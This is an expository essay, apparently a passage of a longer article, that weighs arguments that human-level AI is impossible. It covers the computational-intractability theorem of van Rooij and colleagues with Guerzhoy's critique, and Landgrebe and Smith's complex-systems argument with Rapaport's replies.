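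Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. One could look for a hard part of it, since people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key used only once. But people can't predict them either, so this is hardly a test of general intelligence. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the person's intermediate steps. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, because a learner whose bias suited human behaviour could succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find such a bias, and does not claim to have proved that they can build a general intelligence.

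His paper appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### What the theorem still establishes

Guerzhoy returned to the proof in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) and wrote that it does show that, under standard assumptions, a fast program can generate some patterns that no fast method can learn. This is more informative than the no-free-lunch theorem because a short, fast program predicts these patterns perfectly, yet no fast method can find that program.

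The proof covers only learners that keep their programs within the size limit, because in the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance a longer program might do better. This gap matters little, because a good cipher would also defeat a fast learner that used longer programs.

So a search may not find an adequate design even if one exists and the data are perfect. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. This is a sound objection to the argument that engineers are bound to reproduce human thought because it is a kind of computation.

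However, a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the cases people care about are easy. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from a fast method for all such problems, while encryption remains unbroken. It is an empirical question whether predicting human behaviour is more like the easy cases or more like breaking encryption, and the success of language models suggests that much of human behaviour is learnable.

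A weaker form of the claim that AI systems are "decoys" does not need the theorem. As van Rooij and colleagues point out, different procedures can produce the same behaviour, so a program that talks like a person may work quite differently inside, and psychologists should not treat it as an explanation of how people talk. It is encouraging for engineers that more than one procedure can work, because each is another design that a search could find.

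### Intelligence that a physical process produced

Guerzhoy has another objection, which applies to people who believe that human language results from physical processes. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions a fast method can check. Suppose that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP. Since the Earth has produced such creatures, either P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should sooner accept that P = NP.

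The observer selection effect makes the unlikely event harder to dismiss than it sounds. A third possibility is that the problem is intractable in general but has easy cases, and that evolution had to solve only one of them.

The dilemma does little to undermine the theorem itself, because AI-by-Learning means learning from records of human behaviour. Evolution had no such records and selected animals that survived and reproduced. The dilemma does more to undermine the broader claim in the paper's abstract that creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", since that would seem to apply to any process. But even if the problem is tractable, solving it may take more computing power than engineers have, just as repeating evolution on a computer would.

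### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reach a similar conclusion by a different route in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the argument of the 2023 edition. Its main steps are:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
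2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Mathematics cannot provide such a model of a complex system.
5. So human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of its history and averaging over space and time loses information about it, not merely when it has many parts. They hold that even an approximate model of such a system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. They regard turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems, yet mathematicians cannot predict it exactly.

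The environment raises the same difficulty, because an AI agent has to cope with a world shaped by other complex systems, including people and their languages. What people say depends on their intentions at the time, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that no fixed distribution exists from which engineers could draw adequate training examples. This argument directly challenges large language models, which learn from such examples. The dependence on history is less of an obstacle for these models, because a transformer can use everything earlier in the text.

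### Doing the job without a model of the brain

Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, rejects the third step. He distinguishes *emulating* a system, which means going through the same internal steps, from *simulating* it, which only requires producing the same outputs from the same inputs. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both get 180 for 12 × 15, but the calculator works in binary and contains no model of the child. Rapaport thinks a general intelligence needs only simulation, and that it doesn't have to match any particular person as long as its abilities fall within the human range.

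Landgrebe and Smith assume that a machine must share the brain's organisation, and perhaps its mechanism, to match its function. Evolution gives a further reason to doubt this, because it produced brains without a mathematical model of anything. A program searching for network designs does not need a model of the brain either.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a program is itself a mathematical model. Even a system that is not modeled on the brain must respond correctly to a complicated world, and they think no model can do that well enough. Rapaport answers that a model can do well enough without being perfect. People live in the same world with incomplete knowledge, so if its complexity made competence impossible, people would be incompetent too. He adds that every useful model has to leave things out, since an agent that attended to everything could not act in time.

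Self-driving cars illustrate the disagreement. Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, and say it is unattainable where complex systems are involved. Rapaport would instead ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

Exponentially growing errors also do not prevent an agent from acting well. An error of one millimetre that doubles every second exceeds a kilometre after 20 seconds. A driver who closed their eyes for that long would crash, but one who keeps looking at the road can correct the error while it is small. This is Brooks's point that an agent can use the world itself as its model. Such an agent still needs to predict, but its predictions don't have to be accurate as far ahead.

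Predictions can also be useful without being exact. Fortnow argues in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that machine learning models handle complex systems better by using probabilities. A model may be unable to predict the next digit in a complicated stream of 0s and 1s, yet correctly give each digit a probability of one half. Likewise, a language model can give probabilities for the next word without having to predict which one a speaker will choose.

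### Two meanings of "cannot"

Rapaport also finds an ambiguity in the fourth step. "Mathematics cannot model complex systems" may mean that no method now known can do it, or that no method ever could. The conclusion follows only from the second meaning. Mathematicians have proved some claims of this kind. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, whose arguments rest mostly on the limits of "known" or "existing" mathematics.

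Landgrebe and Smith say that overcoming these limits would take a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus. This doesn't show that another such advance is coming, but engineers don't need one if a partial model is enough.

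Rapaport grants that the book may at best show that statistical learning by neural networks is not enough on its own. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT lacked real reasoning and planning, and he expected general intelligence to need explicit rules and common-sense knowledge as well. Language models have since become much more capable. Landgrebe and Smith also said that nobody could collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Today's models respond appropriately in a great many conversations but still make mistakes, so the claim can hold only if "any" means every conversation.

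Landgrebe and Smith's argument would be more defensible if it were limited to exact prediction. Nobody is likely to predict in detail what a particular person will do over many years, or to build software that reproduces a particular brain perfectly. Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) defend a related but more careful claim in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*. They argue that, under certain conditions, complexity could make it impossible in principle to explain the mind in terms of the brain, even if the mind is entirely physical. This would be a problem for engineers who hope to understand the brain before copying it, but it would not stop a search that tests designs by what they do.

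Landgrebe and Smith may also be right that nobody can prove mathematically how a machine will behave in an open environment full of people. Legg's result on proofs sets a similar limit for very general predictors. In both cases, engineers could build a capable machine but would have to judge its reliability by tests rather than proof.
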